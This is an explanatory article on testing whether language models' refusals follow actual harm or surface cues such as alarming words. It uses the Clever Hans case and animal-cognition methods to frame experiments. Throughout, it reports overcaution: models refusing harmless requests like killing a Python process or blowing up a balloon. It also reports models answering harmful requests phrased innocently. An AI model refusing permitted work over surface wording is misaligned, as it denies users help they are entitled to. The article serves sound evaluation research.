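# Testing Whether a Language Model's Refusals Track Harm or Surface Cues

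## Refusals, alarming words and the Clever Hans problem

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to carry out some requests and refuse others. A refusal is a response in which the model declines the user's request, either entirely or in the part that matters. It may be a one-sentence apology or several paragraphs of advice that leave out what the user asked for. Developers want the model to refuse when helping would do damage. A model that refused everything would be safe but useless, so they also want to avoid over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests.

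Developers teach models to refuse largely by example, and it is hard to know what a model has learned from the examples. It may have learned a concept of harm, meaning here the ability to sort requests by the damage that helping would do, even when the form of the request changes or the case is new. Or it may have learned surface cues, which are words, phrasings and topics that usually accompany harm in the data but don't make a request harmful.

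### How models learn to refuse

Training usually has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model requests paired with the responses they want, and adjust its internal numbers to make those responses more probable. For a harmful request, that response is a refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the typical refusal in such data into a stock phrase ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. In their experiments, 256 refusal examples mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions were enough to make two small open models refuse at least 98% of the plainly harmful requests in two standard test sets.

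The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, people or another model score them, and training shifts the model towards the kinds of responses that scored well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed the scoring for GPT-5. Training for earlier models rewarded them for refusing or complying correctly. The newer reward is r = h × s, where h is the helpfulness of the response and s is its safety, each between 0 and 1. A response with seriously unsafe content has s = 0, so its reward is zero however helpful it is, while a safe but useless response gets a low reward. A model trained this way will often give general information and withhold the dangerous detail, so the definition of refusal has to include declining "in the part that matters".

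A request can be blocked by the model itself or by a safety classifier, a separate program that flags or stops dangerous use. OpenAI uses both trained refusals and classifiers. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1 would continue to block some harmless uses. Researchers who count those blocks as refusals are testing the model and its classifiers together, rather than the model alone.

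Both stages reward the right response, but neither guarantees that the model gives it for the right reason. Harmful requests often contain alarming words, such as "kill" or "steal", that also have harmless uses. Suppose "kill" appears in the training data almost only in requests that the model should refuse. Then a model that refuses at the word "kill" and a model that refuses when somebody would get hurt give the same responses and earn the same reward. They will also agree on new requests that resemble the old ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that fine-tuning also teaches models to associate the harmless wording in harmful requests with refusal.

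The general name for this is a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) calls a correlation spurious when it links the right answer to a feature irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. The paper's running example is a program that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the program learns to sort by background, scores well, and fails on a landbird photographed at a lake. Models often rely on the shortcut because it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant feature.

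Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that careless data collection creates. The correlation between alarming words and harmful requests probably has both sources. People who want to do harm use such words more often, and a training set that leaves out the words' everyday uses strengthens the correlation.

### Two errors and a first test

A model that bases its refusals on alarming words will waste users' time by refusing harmless requests that sound bad. It will also answer harmful requests that sound innocent, which defeats the purpose of its refusal training.

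Yuan and colleagues report a case that points to the second error. OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same technical information, which has both legitimate and dangerous uses. It fully answered the one that read like a neutral engineering question and refused the one with slightly more suggestive wording. Wording can be evidence of a user's intent, but neither request stated a purpose, so it is hard to defend both responses. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason about a written safety policy before answering, yet the model was still sensitive to phrasing. This is only one example, and Yuan and colleagues chose it to motivate a replacement for refusal training.

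The first error has a well-known test. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe requests, 25 for each of ten types. Every one is a single English question that a person would see at once to be harmless, but that shares its vocabulary or its topic with harmful ones. Four of the types turn on how a word is used:

- homonyms, as in "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running program;
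- figures of speech, such as killing time;
- safe targets, such as killing weeds in a garden;
- safe contexts, such as a knockout punch in boxing.

The other six depend more on topic. They ask about historical events, definitions of alarming terms, private details of public figures or institutions, private details of fictional characters, real discrimination against nonsensical groups (for example, why white grapes should not have children), and nonsensical discrimination against real groups.

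A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these questions. Röttger and colleagues therefore added 200 unsafe contrasts. (There are 200 rather than 250 because in the discrimination and privacy types each unsafe question serves as the contrast for two safe ones.) They made the contrasts by changing the safe questions as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Both versions contain "kill", so a model that goes by that word alone has to treat them alike, even though only the second is harmful.

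Results varied widely among the 2023 models. With its original system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation), Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. A Mistral model with no safety instructions refused almost none of the safe questions, but it also answered most of the unsafe ones. GPT-4 did best, fully refusing 6.4% of the safe questions and answering only one unsafe question.

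Röttger and colleagues blamed "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words and phrases. They suspected that "killing" had occurred mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety data, but they could not check because Meta had not published the data. Their own results suggest another cause as well. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 safe-context questions, even though in most cases it recognised that the question was about a game or a film. This looks more like a blanket rule about a topic than a misreading of a word, but such a rule is still not a response to harm.

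XSTest's rates for those models are out of date. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, and OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor and refused needlessly less often. Small open models can still refuse many safe requests. When Kim and Kim fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on refusals that began with the stock phrase, it answered only 39% of XSTest's safe questions and declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. When they removed the phrase but kept the rationale, it answered 71%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on the other. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock phrase pushes models towards relying on surface cues.

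Better scores help users, but they don't show what a model has learned. A developer can lower over-refusal by adding many harmless sentences with "kill" in them to the training data. The model might then learn a concept of harm or only a longer list of exceptions, and it could pass the test either way. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that XSTest can demonstrate specific weaknesses in a model but cannot establish general strengths. Their suite also reveals little about the second error, because its unsafe questions are edits of questions that already sounded alarming.

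### The horse that seemed to count

Psychologists faced the same difficulty in Berlin in 1904. A former mathematics teacher named von Osten had spent four years teaching a horse, Hans, to answer questions by tapping a forefoot. Hans appeared to add, read, spell, tell the date and name musical notes. He could do this for strangers even when von Osten was absent, so fraud seemed unlikely.

In September thirteen men, among them a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to look for tricks. They each watched a different part of von Osten's body, such as his head or his right hand, and saw no tricks. In their report they ruled out deliberate signals and unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar", and recommended a serious investigation. The commission had not certified a thinking horse, although many people thought it had, and the mistake still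 appears in some modern retellings. Stumpf later explained that the wording left room for unintentional signs of a kind nobody yet knew.

Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst carried out the investigation. In his first control, he asked questions to which nobody present knew the answer (Pfungst, 1911, *Clever Hans*). To test reading, the experimenters showed number cards to the horse alone. To test addition, two men each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst alternated these trials with ordinary ones, so tiredness or sulking could not explain the failures. In one run, Hans tapped 14 for a card marked 8 that the questioner had not seen, then 8 once the questioner knew the number. Under the same two conditions, he tapped 8 and then 4 for a card marked 4.

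In the second control, Hans wore large blinders and could hear, but not see, the questioner standing beside him. The questioner then stepped forward into view and asked again with the blinders still on, so discomfort from the blinders could not explain the difference in Hans's answers either.

| Pfungst's test | Correct in the ordinary condition | Correct under the control |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% of 42 (questioner knew the number) | 8% of 49 (nobody knew) |
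| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 (questioner knew its place) | 0 of 12 (questioner did not know) |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 (sum known) | 3 of 31 (sum unknown) |
| Tapping a requested number in large blinders | 89% of 56 (questioner seen) | 6% of 35 (questioner not seen) |

An earlier attempt with smaller blinders shows how easily an unreliable control can mislead. Hans strained to see round them, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had succeeded. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those doubtful trials. Had Pfungst counted them as "not seen", as von Osten did, Hans would have appeared to get a little over half the answers right without visual help, and the true explanation would have looked wrong.

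The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and Hans stopped. He could also perform for a questioner who had turned his back, so accounts that say he read faces are slightly wrong. Pfungst then confirmed the explanation by giving the signals on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20 times. Hans also tapped 14 times for the sum of 3 and 4, because Pfungst did not move until then.

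How Hans learned this is directly relevant to refusal training. Von Osten meant to teach him about numbers, using wooden pins, balls on a counting frame and spoken words, and gave him a piece of carrot for each right answer. The pins, balls and words kept changing. Only the movement at the final tap was present every time Hans earned a carrot, so the carrots taught him to respond to the movement. Nobody had intended this, and his errors didn't reveal it. He was often off by one and did worse on large numbers, as a pupil might, but he did worse on large numbers because the questioner's attention slipped during long counts.

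Thousands of spectators had seen Hans succeed, but their observations were very weak evidence that he could count. An observation changes the odds between two explanations by the ratio of its probabilities under each. A horse that counts and a horse that watches heads should both do well when a knowledgeable questioner stands in plain view, so the ratio is close to 1, and repeating the performance barely changes the odds. On a card that nobody else has seen, a horse that reads should do about as well as before, while a horse that watches heads should drop to chance. An ordinary refusal test has the same weakness as Hans's usual performance, because its harmful requests sound harmful and its harmless ones sound harmless, so a model should score well whether its refusals track harm or surface cues.

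The comparison has limits. Pfungst could put a blinder between the horse and the cue, but an experimenter can't hide the wording of a request from a language model, because the wording also conveys the harm. The experimenter can only change the wording while keeping the harm fixed, or the reverse, and then check that nothing else changed. Hans also showed no arithmetic ability in these tests, whereas a model may well respond partly to harm and partly to cues.

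Several researchers now want AI testing to borrow from the study of animals and infants. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued for this in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, titled *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*. In a written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she tells the story of Hans, cites the principles that Rane and colleagues took from animal cognition, and says that AI researchers rarely design controls for other strategies that could produce a high score. Her own group's results give reason for concern about this. When AI models solved a set of visual puzzles correctly, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, agree that it is dangerous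 to credit machines with too much, but warn equally against crediting them with too little. Early studies concluded that dogs cannot keep track of a hidden object that moves, but the container used in the test had distracted them, and studies with other measures now suggest that they can. Likewise, a model that answers a strangely worded harmful request may have failed to understand the request rather than lack a concept of harm.

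## Deciding in advance what would count as a concept of harm

Pfungst had to decide whether a horse was counting or watching people. A language model's refusals have at least five possible explanations, and several of them predict the same behaviour on most requests. A researcher who doesn't distinguish them before testing will be able to fit almost any result to the explanation they prefer.

### Five explanations of a refusal

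The model may react to particular words, for example by refusing "How do I shoot a portrait in low light?" because "shoot" is common in requests about guns.

A model's refusals may depend on topic, phrasing or style rather than harm. The question "Why did medieval kings employ food tasters?" contains no alarming word, but a model that avoids the topic of poisoning will refuse to answer it.

Or the model may refuse a request because the whole sentence resembles one that it learned to refuse. If its training data included a refusal to explain how to enter a neighbour's house unheard, it may also refuse "How can I get into my house without waking the baby?" Animals sometimes learn in this piecemeal way. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe chimpanzees that saw a sample and earned food by picking its match from several choices. The chimpanzees were right more than 90%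 of the time, as if they had grasped sameness, but further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about what to choose when. Pigeons on a similar task memorised their answers when the set had 24 items, and switched to a general rule when it had up to 768. The variety of a model's refusal data may likewise affect whether it learns a general rule.

The fourth explanation, which developers hope is correct, is that the model responds to the harm that helping would cause. Such a model would give a recipe for almond cake but object if the user added that the guest of honour is allergic to nuts.

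Finally, the model may have learned its developer's list of forbidden requests. If the developer has forbidden it to recommend political parties, it will refuse to answer "Which party should I vote for?", even though a suggestion would hardly hurt anyone.

A developer's list of forbidden requests overlaps with harm but doesn't match it exactly. Developers may forbid harmless things for legal or commercial reasons. They also leave out some harms, because they didn't think of them or because they judged that refusing would do users more harm than good. For example, a model with no rule against giving betting tips might give them to somebody who mentions having already lost the month's rent. A developer may be content with a model that follows the list, but the list gives no guidance on requests outside it, whereas a model that responds to harm itself should be able to handle a danger that nobody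 wrote down.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a model has a concept of harm or has learned a list of rules from its developer's policy. Outside researchers know only the published part of that policy. Applying a rule as general as "don't help users injure people" to new cases also takes a concept of harm, so the list is a rival explanation only when its entries are narrow enough for the model to learn one by one.

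More than one explanation can also be true of the same model. Its refusals might depend on single words when the subject is weapons and on likely harm when the subject is medicine.

### What a concept requires

Harvester ants identify dead nestmates by smell and carry them to a refuse pile. They do the same with almost any object daubed with oleic acid, a product of decay, including a living ant. Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, use this case to distinguish recognising a dead ant from recognising it *as* dead. The ants can do the first, because the smell and death go together in an ordinary nest, but not the second, because nothing but the smell is a sign of death for them. Similarly, a model that refuses at the word "kill" recognises many harmful requests without recognising them as harmful.

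Correct sorting is therefore weak evidence of a concept. Pigeons can learn to peck at photographs that contain trees, even distant or partly visible ones, but not at a picture of celery. Many writers took this as proof that pigeons have a concept of a tree. Allen and Hauser respond that a person can learn to pick distributors out of a heap of engine parts by their shape, without knowing what a distributor does. Someone who knows what it does can also accept one with an unfamiliar shape and reject a lookalike. Similarly, a request is harmful because of what would follow from helping, and two harmful requests need not look alike.

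Allen and Hauser propose two signs of a concept that an experiment could detect. The animal should be able to draw information from varied inputs and use it in a range of situations, and to change what it takes as evidence. To test the second ability, they imagine a researcher drugging one member of a group so that it appears dead, then letting the others see it revive. Later the researcher drugs the same animal again, and after that a different one. If the others react each time as they would to a corpse, they probably don't distinguish death from its outward signs. If they stop treating any animal's limp body as proof of death, but still react normally when they have seen an animal killed, they probably have a concept of death. In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), Allen later looked for a similar ability in animals, that of noticing some of their own sorting mistakes and sorting better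 as a result.

Some philosophers think having a concept requires more. *What Frege asked Alex the Parrot* recounts that Robert Brandom compares parrots to thermostats because he thinks they cannot grasp the inferences that connect concepts. On this view, a parrot that said "red" at every red object would still lack the concept of red if it could not infer that the object was coloured.

These proposals require a model to sort cases correctly, ignore irrelevant changes, extend the category to new cases, and use it in inference. Refusals can provide evidence of the first three, and a model needs only those three to sort requests by damage across forms and cases. Refusals provide only partial evidence of the fourth. A tester can add a fact, such as the nut allergy, and see whether the model's response changes, which it should do only if the model connects the fact with a consequence. But a model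 that has the category should also be able to rank two dangers or suggest a safer plan, and a count of refusals doesn't measure either ability.

Asking the model what harm is would not show whether it has a concept of harm, because its training data contains many definitions that it can repeat. Rane and colleagues note that language models will generally define or demonstrate a form of reasoning persuasively when asked. But when the researchers tested one model on that reasoning, its performance depended heavily on how they posed the problem.

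### Morgan's canon and its critics

The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan described a fox terrier, Tony, who let himself out of the garden by putting his head under the latch of the gate, lifting it and waiting for the gate to swing open. Tony may have only associated the latch with getting out, without knowing how it worked, though his behavior looked planned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* quotes Morgan's canon, the rule he drew up in 1894, which forbids explaining an action by "a higher psychical faculty" if a faculty "lower in the psychological scale" would account for it. Under this rule, researchers studying refusals would assume that a model reacts to words or other surface cues until an experiment rules that out.

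Critics object that the canon biases research towards denying abilities. Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss argue that failing to credit an animal with an ability it has is as much an error as crediting it with one it lacks, and that researchers should not worry more about one than the other. A rule that guards against only one of these errors will tend to produce more of the other.

It is also unclear which explanation is simpler. Chimpanzees can take into account what a competitor can see when they decide whether to go for food. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call think the simpler explanation is that chimpanzees understand seeing, rather than that they have learned a separate rule for every situation. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk think it is simpler to suppose that chimpanzees only read behaviour, since an animal that inferred what others see would have to read behaviour as well. The same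 argument could arise over a model's refusals. One concept of harm might replace hundreds of rules about words, but a model must process the words anyway to judge the harm.

Morgan did not base his canon on simplicity. On one reading of his work, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, he argued that higher faculties evolved from lower ones and are therefore rarer in nature. A language model has no such ancestry, so this argument does not apply to it. Trained networks often take shortcuts, which is a better reason to suspect surface cues in models. This justifies testing for surface cues early and thoroughly, but not concluding from an inconclusive test that they drive the refusals.

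How much evidence to demand depends partly on the consequences of each possible mistake. A developer who wrongly concludes that a model has a concept of harm may rely on its refusals in situations where they will fail. A developer who wrongly concludes that the model lacks one may add crude filters that block harmless requests, or retrain a model that was working. The first mistake seems worse when the possible damage is severe, and the second when the damage is slight and there are many users.

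People should also be able to meet the standard. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, warns against "anthropofabulation", scoring a machine or an animal against an inflated picture of human thought. People's judgements of harm probably shift with wording too. A tester can check this by giving human raters the same requests, and should not fail a model for an inconsistency that the raters share.

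### Abilities that a bad test hides

Research on dogs shows how a test can hide an ability. Experimenters let dogs watch a treat go into one of two containers at the ends of a beam. When they rotated the beam 180 degrees, the dogs found the treat only 34% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. On its own, that score would have supported the early conclusion that dogs lacked the ability.

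The half turn, however, put the empty container where the full one had been, so the scene looked unchanged and the dogs tended to go to the old place. After a quarter turn, which left neither container in an old position, they found the treat 82% of the time. They did about as well (81%) when the beam stayed still and their owners led them halfway round it. When a screen hid the quarter turn, their success rate fell to 53%, so they were not simply smelling the food.

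A sceptic can still explain the successful searches by association, arguing that the dogs had learned to connect a bowl with food and then connected the container with the bowl. Evidence from tasks that don't require the dog to search is therefore valuable. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Zentall and Pattison, 2016) reports that dogs look longer at a screen that seems to pass through an object behind it, and at an object that appears to have changed colour or size while hidden.

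A model can fail a refusal test for equally uninformative reasons, such as misreading the request. Voudouris and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and the way a long number splits into tokens can cause arithmetic errors. When researchers reduced this problem, the models' arithmetic improved greatly. A tester can check for misreading by having the model restate the request in plain terms.

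The other reason is policy. The model may recognise the harm and answer because its training permits it, as with the betting tips. The tester can check this by asking in a separate conversation who might be hurt if somebody followed the advice. If the model names the gambler, its failure to refuse reflects the developer's policy and isn't evidence that the model missed the harm. This check is more useful for interpreting answers than for interpreting refusals, because a model that can name a danger when asked may still refuse for unrelated reasons.

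Allen and Hauser faced the same difficulty with monkeys. They imagined playing a dead infant's recorded distress call to its mother. If she ignored the call, she might have understood that the infant was dead, but she might also have been busy, not heard it, or mistaken it for another infant's. A missing refusal is just as ambiguous, so a tester needs to check comprehension and policy before counting it against the model.

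### Five principles and a case study

Rane and colleagues draw five principles for testing language models from research on animals.

The first is to design controls adversarially, by looking for other explanations of a success and running experiments that could confirm them. The controls that exposed the chimpanzees' 17 rules are an example.

The second is to vary the materials, since removing one cue can create another. Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace tested whether macaques could judge the number of shapes in a display. The monkeys might have relied on the total dark area, so the researchers held it constant. But that made the shapes smaller in displays that had more of them, so the monkeys could have relied on size. Brannon and Terrace ended up using seven sets of displays, each designed to rule out a different way of succeeding without number. Similarly, rewriting harmful requests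 in calmer language may make them longer, so a researcher has to check that the model isn't reacting to length.

The third principle is to study the kinds of failure as well as the score. The dogs' 34% was informative because it was below chance, which suggested that the old location was causing their errors.

The fourth is to keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about the mechanism behind it. Adult meerkats bring injured prey to young pups and do so less as the pups grow. This works as teaching, but nobody knows whether the adults represent what the pups know, so biologists call it "functional" teaching. A model that has passed only behavioural tests could be said to have a functional concept of harm in the same sense.

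The fifth principle is to give the subject a task in which it can show the ability if it has it.

The case study in *Position* applies the principles to transitive inference, the step from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" to "A is bigger than C". It tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed, so the design matters more than the scores. GPT-4o answered all of the shortest problems correctly. The researchers then gave it chains of seven items and asked about every pair. It scored 97% when the items were animal names in their true order of size, 92% when they were random strings of characters, and 78% when they were animal names in reversed order, so that the premises contradicted the facts.

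Comparing the three lists helps separate inference from prior knowledge. In the true order, GPT-4o could have answered from what it knew about animals, so its 97% score is weak evidence of inference. With random strings, it could not use that knowledge. In the reversed order, a model that relied only on knowledge would get nearly everything wrong, while one that relied only on inference would score no worse. GPT-4o's score of 78% suggests that it mostly inferred, with some interference from what it knew. Researchers can test refusals in the same way, using requests whose wording matches the harm, is unrelated to it, or suggests the opposite.

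The last experiment, which used no word for "bigger", is harder to interpret. GPT-4o saw two words at a time, chose one, and was told whether it was right. The seven words had a hidden order, and the 60 training trials showed only neighbouring pairs. The model learned each pair within three to five trials, but on new pairs, such as the second word against the sixth, it scored 40%, roughly chance. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability for transitive inference. But the model also had to guess that the feedback reflected an order, which nobody had told it. It may have failed at that step rather than at the inference, much as the dogs failed at the half turn. The gap between 92% and 78% is better evidence, because only the content of the list changed.

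### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the response each explanation predicts if it fully accounts for a model's behavior. "Close" means close to an example the model learned to refuse.

| Test item | Words | Topic or style | Resemblance | Damage | Developer's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request with an alarming word (shooting a portrait) | Refuses | Answers | Refuses if close | Answers | Answers |
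| Harmless request on an alarming topic (food tasters) | Answers | Refuses | Refuses if close | Answers | Answers |
| Harmful request in calm words on an everyday topic | Answers | Answers | Refuses if close | Refuses | Refuses if listed |
| Familiar harmful request without its alarming words, topic and style kept | Answers | Refuses | Refuses less as the wording moves away | Refuses | Refuses |
| New kind of harm, calmly worded and on no list | Answers | Answers | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
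| Harmless request plus a fact that makes it harmful (the nut allergy) | No change | No change | Little change | Starts to refuse | Changes only if a rule covers it |
| Harmless request that the developer forbids (which party to vote for) | Answers | Answers | Refuses if close | Answers | Refuses |

No single row separates all five explanations. A model that responds to damage and a model that has learned a good list behave alike on the first four rows, so a researcher who uses only those rows cannot tell the two models apart, however many requests the test contains. The last three rows can separate them. The evidence is the whole pattern of successes and errors, which Alex Taylor and colleagues, in work on animals, call a signature.

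The researcher should fix the predictions before seeing any data, because both sides can explain nearly any result afterwards. Suppose a model refuses 90% of a set of harmful requests and 60% of the reworded versions. Someone who believes the model has a concept of harm can attribute the 30-point drop to misreading, while a sceptic can attribute the remaining 60% to a subtler cue. Either may be right, but neither made a prediction that the result could have contradicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same habit in research on whether chimpanzees understand other minds, where researchers have blamed some negative results on poor experimental design and kept the hypothesis. Sometimes the design really was poor, as it was for the dogs, so researchers should allow such explanations but state in advance which ones they will accept.

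Psychologists do this through pre-registration. They publish their methods and statistical analyses before they collect data, so they can't adjust either to get the result they hoped for. For a refusal test, the registered plan would contain the table, with numbers in place of words like "less" and "little". It would state how large a drop after rewording would count against the damage explanation, and what the researcher will conclude if the results fall between two columns. It would also set the comprehension check and the rule for dropping an item that the model misread, and apply both to refused and answered requests.

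## Finding the surface cues a model responds to

Researchers can only control for the cues on their list. The men who inspected von Osten looked for familiar kinds of signal and missed the one that Hans was following. Someone testing a language model can similarly control for "kill" and "bomb" when the model responds to a different word, or to something other than a word. It therefore helps to search for candidate cues before choosing controls. The easiest method is to inspect the model's training data. Adding words to prompts, replacing words in them and scoring a whole vocabulary take progressively more work, but can reveal cues that nobody suspected.

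### Inspecting the training data

If the refusal data is available, a researcher can count how often each word appears in harmful and in harmless requests. Raw percentages mislead, because a rare word may turn up mostly in harmful requests by chance. *Competency Problems* (2021), a study of accidental regularities in language datasets, scores each word with a z-statistic instead:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

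Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share we would expect if the word carried no information about the label. Suppose half the requests in a dataset are harmful, so p₀ is 0.5. If "dagger" appears in 10 requests and 8 of them are harmful, z is 1.9, and chance alone will produce many such scores when thousands of words are tested. If "steal" appears in 400 requests and 260 are harmful, z is 6. Pointwise mutual information, a common alternative, ranks "dagger" higher because in a balanced dataset it depends only on the percentages (80% against 65%).

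*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the words in a prompt could distinguish harmful from harmless items in all 14 public datasets where the check was possible. Its AUC, the chance of scoring a random harmful item above a random harmless one, ranged from 0.70 to 1.00.

The source of the examples can also become a cue. Developers often combine several collections, and if one contains only attacks, its style will correlate with the label "harmful". In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, collections with a single label contributed most of the shortcuts. A simple classifier using a language model's internal features could also identify which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

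Counting words does not detect grammatical cues. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that refusal depends partly on grammatical form, so a researcher who tests only commands or only questions may get an unrepresentative result. It also found that most requests are commands in the open training data of three model families, Olmo-3, Apertus and Tulu-3. In the Olmo-3 data, commands make up more than 80% at every stage.

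Most developers, including Meta with Llama 2, don't publish the refusal data needed for inspection. Even when the data is available, a count shows only what a model could have learned, so researchers have to experiment on the model to find out what it did learn.

### Adding a word

The simplest experiment is to add one word to a prompt and compare the refusal rates with and without it. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) did this in *Which Words a Model Fears* with eight open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A model may answer a prompt on one attempt and refuse it on the next, so they sampled ten responses to each version and had another AI model label whether each was a refusal.

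The researchers started from 321 prompts that a public dataset labels harmful but that their main test model, Qwen3.5-4B, often answered, because the refusal rate can't rise on a prompt that the model always refuses. They added one word to each prompt from a list of 99 words associated with harm. The word had nothing to do with the request. The refusal rate rose by 32 percentage points when the word came first, 18 when it came in the middle and 30 when it came last. On 130 prompts that all eight models had answered at least some of the time, adding a word at the end raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model.

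One explanation is that the models took the stray word for part of the request. To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked each model, in a separate conversation, to name the word that did not belong. Qwen3.5-4B's refusals rose about as much even on the prompts where it could reliably name the word. But a model may read a prompt differently when answering it. In a later experiment on harmless prompts, 98.6% of the refusals treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. A person who received a question about bread that ended in "bomb" might also wonder what the sender wanted. Adding a word is a good way to find candidate surface cues, but a rise in refusals may partly reflect a misreading of the request.

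### Replacing a word

Replacing a word, rather than adding one, avoids leaving a stray word because the new word fills the old one's role in the sentence. In an early version of this test, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, replaced a random word in ordinary quiz questions with a placeholder named "unethical" and told the model what the placeholder stood for. Three Llama 2 models refused none of the original questions but at least 95% of the altered ones, while GPT-4 refused 10% of the altered questions in one set and 14% in another. Measuring how much of this was due to the odd format would require a placeholder with a neutral name.

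Zhang and colleagues made a more natural swap, replacing one word in each prompt with a synonym that has no association with harm. In "How do I kill the moss on my roof?", for example, "clear" could replace "kill". They tested each model on the prompts it had refused from OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across the eight models. Replacing a word that seemed to have no influence on refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points, so editing alone doesn't explain the drop.

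However, replacing a word with a synonym can change the request, which may justify a different response. An AI model wrote the replacements, and two other AI models judged whether each edited prompt still made the same request. One accepted 61% of the swaps and the other 79%, compared with 86% and 97% of the control swaps. On the pairs that both accepted, replacing the word lowered refusal by 2 to 16 points, compared with 3 to 28 across all pairs. Wording still affected refusal on these pairs, but the larger figures probably include some prompts that had become milder requests.

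On harmful prompts too, refusal depended partly on wording in all eight models, although the responses became at most slightly more harmful.

The researcher also has to decide which word to replace. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) started from a request that the model refused and hid one token at a time behind a neutral mask. They scored each token by how much hiding it changed the log-probability of the refusal, averaged over the refusal's tokens. Scoring a request of L tokens takes only L + 1 passes through the model. They then built harmless training examples around the highest-scoring words. After training on these, a 7-billion-parameter model refused 28% of harmless requests across three test sets, down from 49%. Examples built around randomly chosen words lowered the rate to 35% but reduced safety more. Choosing words by score therefore helped, but most of the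 drop in refusals came from having such examples at all.

In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared 25 models by training a small stand-in classifier for each one to predict which prompts that model would refuse. They then scored individual tokens by their contribution to each classifier's predictions. Models from the same family tended to share cues. The cues for the Qwen and Gemma models included "sneak" and, less predictably, "ians", which may come from names for groups of people, since one source of the prompts was a collection of hate speech. But the scores describe the classifier rather than the model itself, and Pu and colleagues divided each score by the word's frequency in English, which pushes rare fragments up the list. An odd token near the top therefore still needs a replacement test on the real model.

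Another way to check such methods is to compare their output with the words people expect to cause refusals. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 580 prompts, marked the words in each that they thought might cause a refusal, and used the marks to assess three attribution methods. This check is only as good as people's guesses about a model's cues, and the vocabulary scan described below suggests that those guesses are poor.

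### Subtracting the effect of a neutral word

Adding "bomb" to a prompt introduces an alarming word and also interrupts the text. Zhang and colleagues separated these two effects using the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each token and transforms layer by layer. They measured the activations at a late layer, at the last two tokens before the response begins.

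They took 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words. Each pair had one harm word and one neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden" or "illegal" and "compass". They added every word to every prompt, and for each prompt p and word pair w they subtracted the activations with the neutral word from those with the harm word:

D(p,w) = h(p, harm word) − h(p, neutral word)

Whatever the two versions have in common cancels out, including the prompt itself and the fact that something was added to it. They then split the difference into four parts:

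D(p,w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p,w)

The term μ is the average difference over all prompts and word pairs. A(p) is the part specific to a prompt, B(w) is the part specific to a word pair, and I(p,w) is the remainder for that combination. In Qwen3.5-4B, at one of the two tokens, μ accounted for 30% of the squared size of the differences, A(p) for 32%, B(w) for 15% and I(p,w) for 23%. The part common to the harm words was therefore about twice as large, in squared size, as the part that distinguished them. For 21 of the 24 pairs, the average difference pointed in nearly the same direction as μ. The exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effect on refusal.

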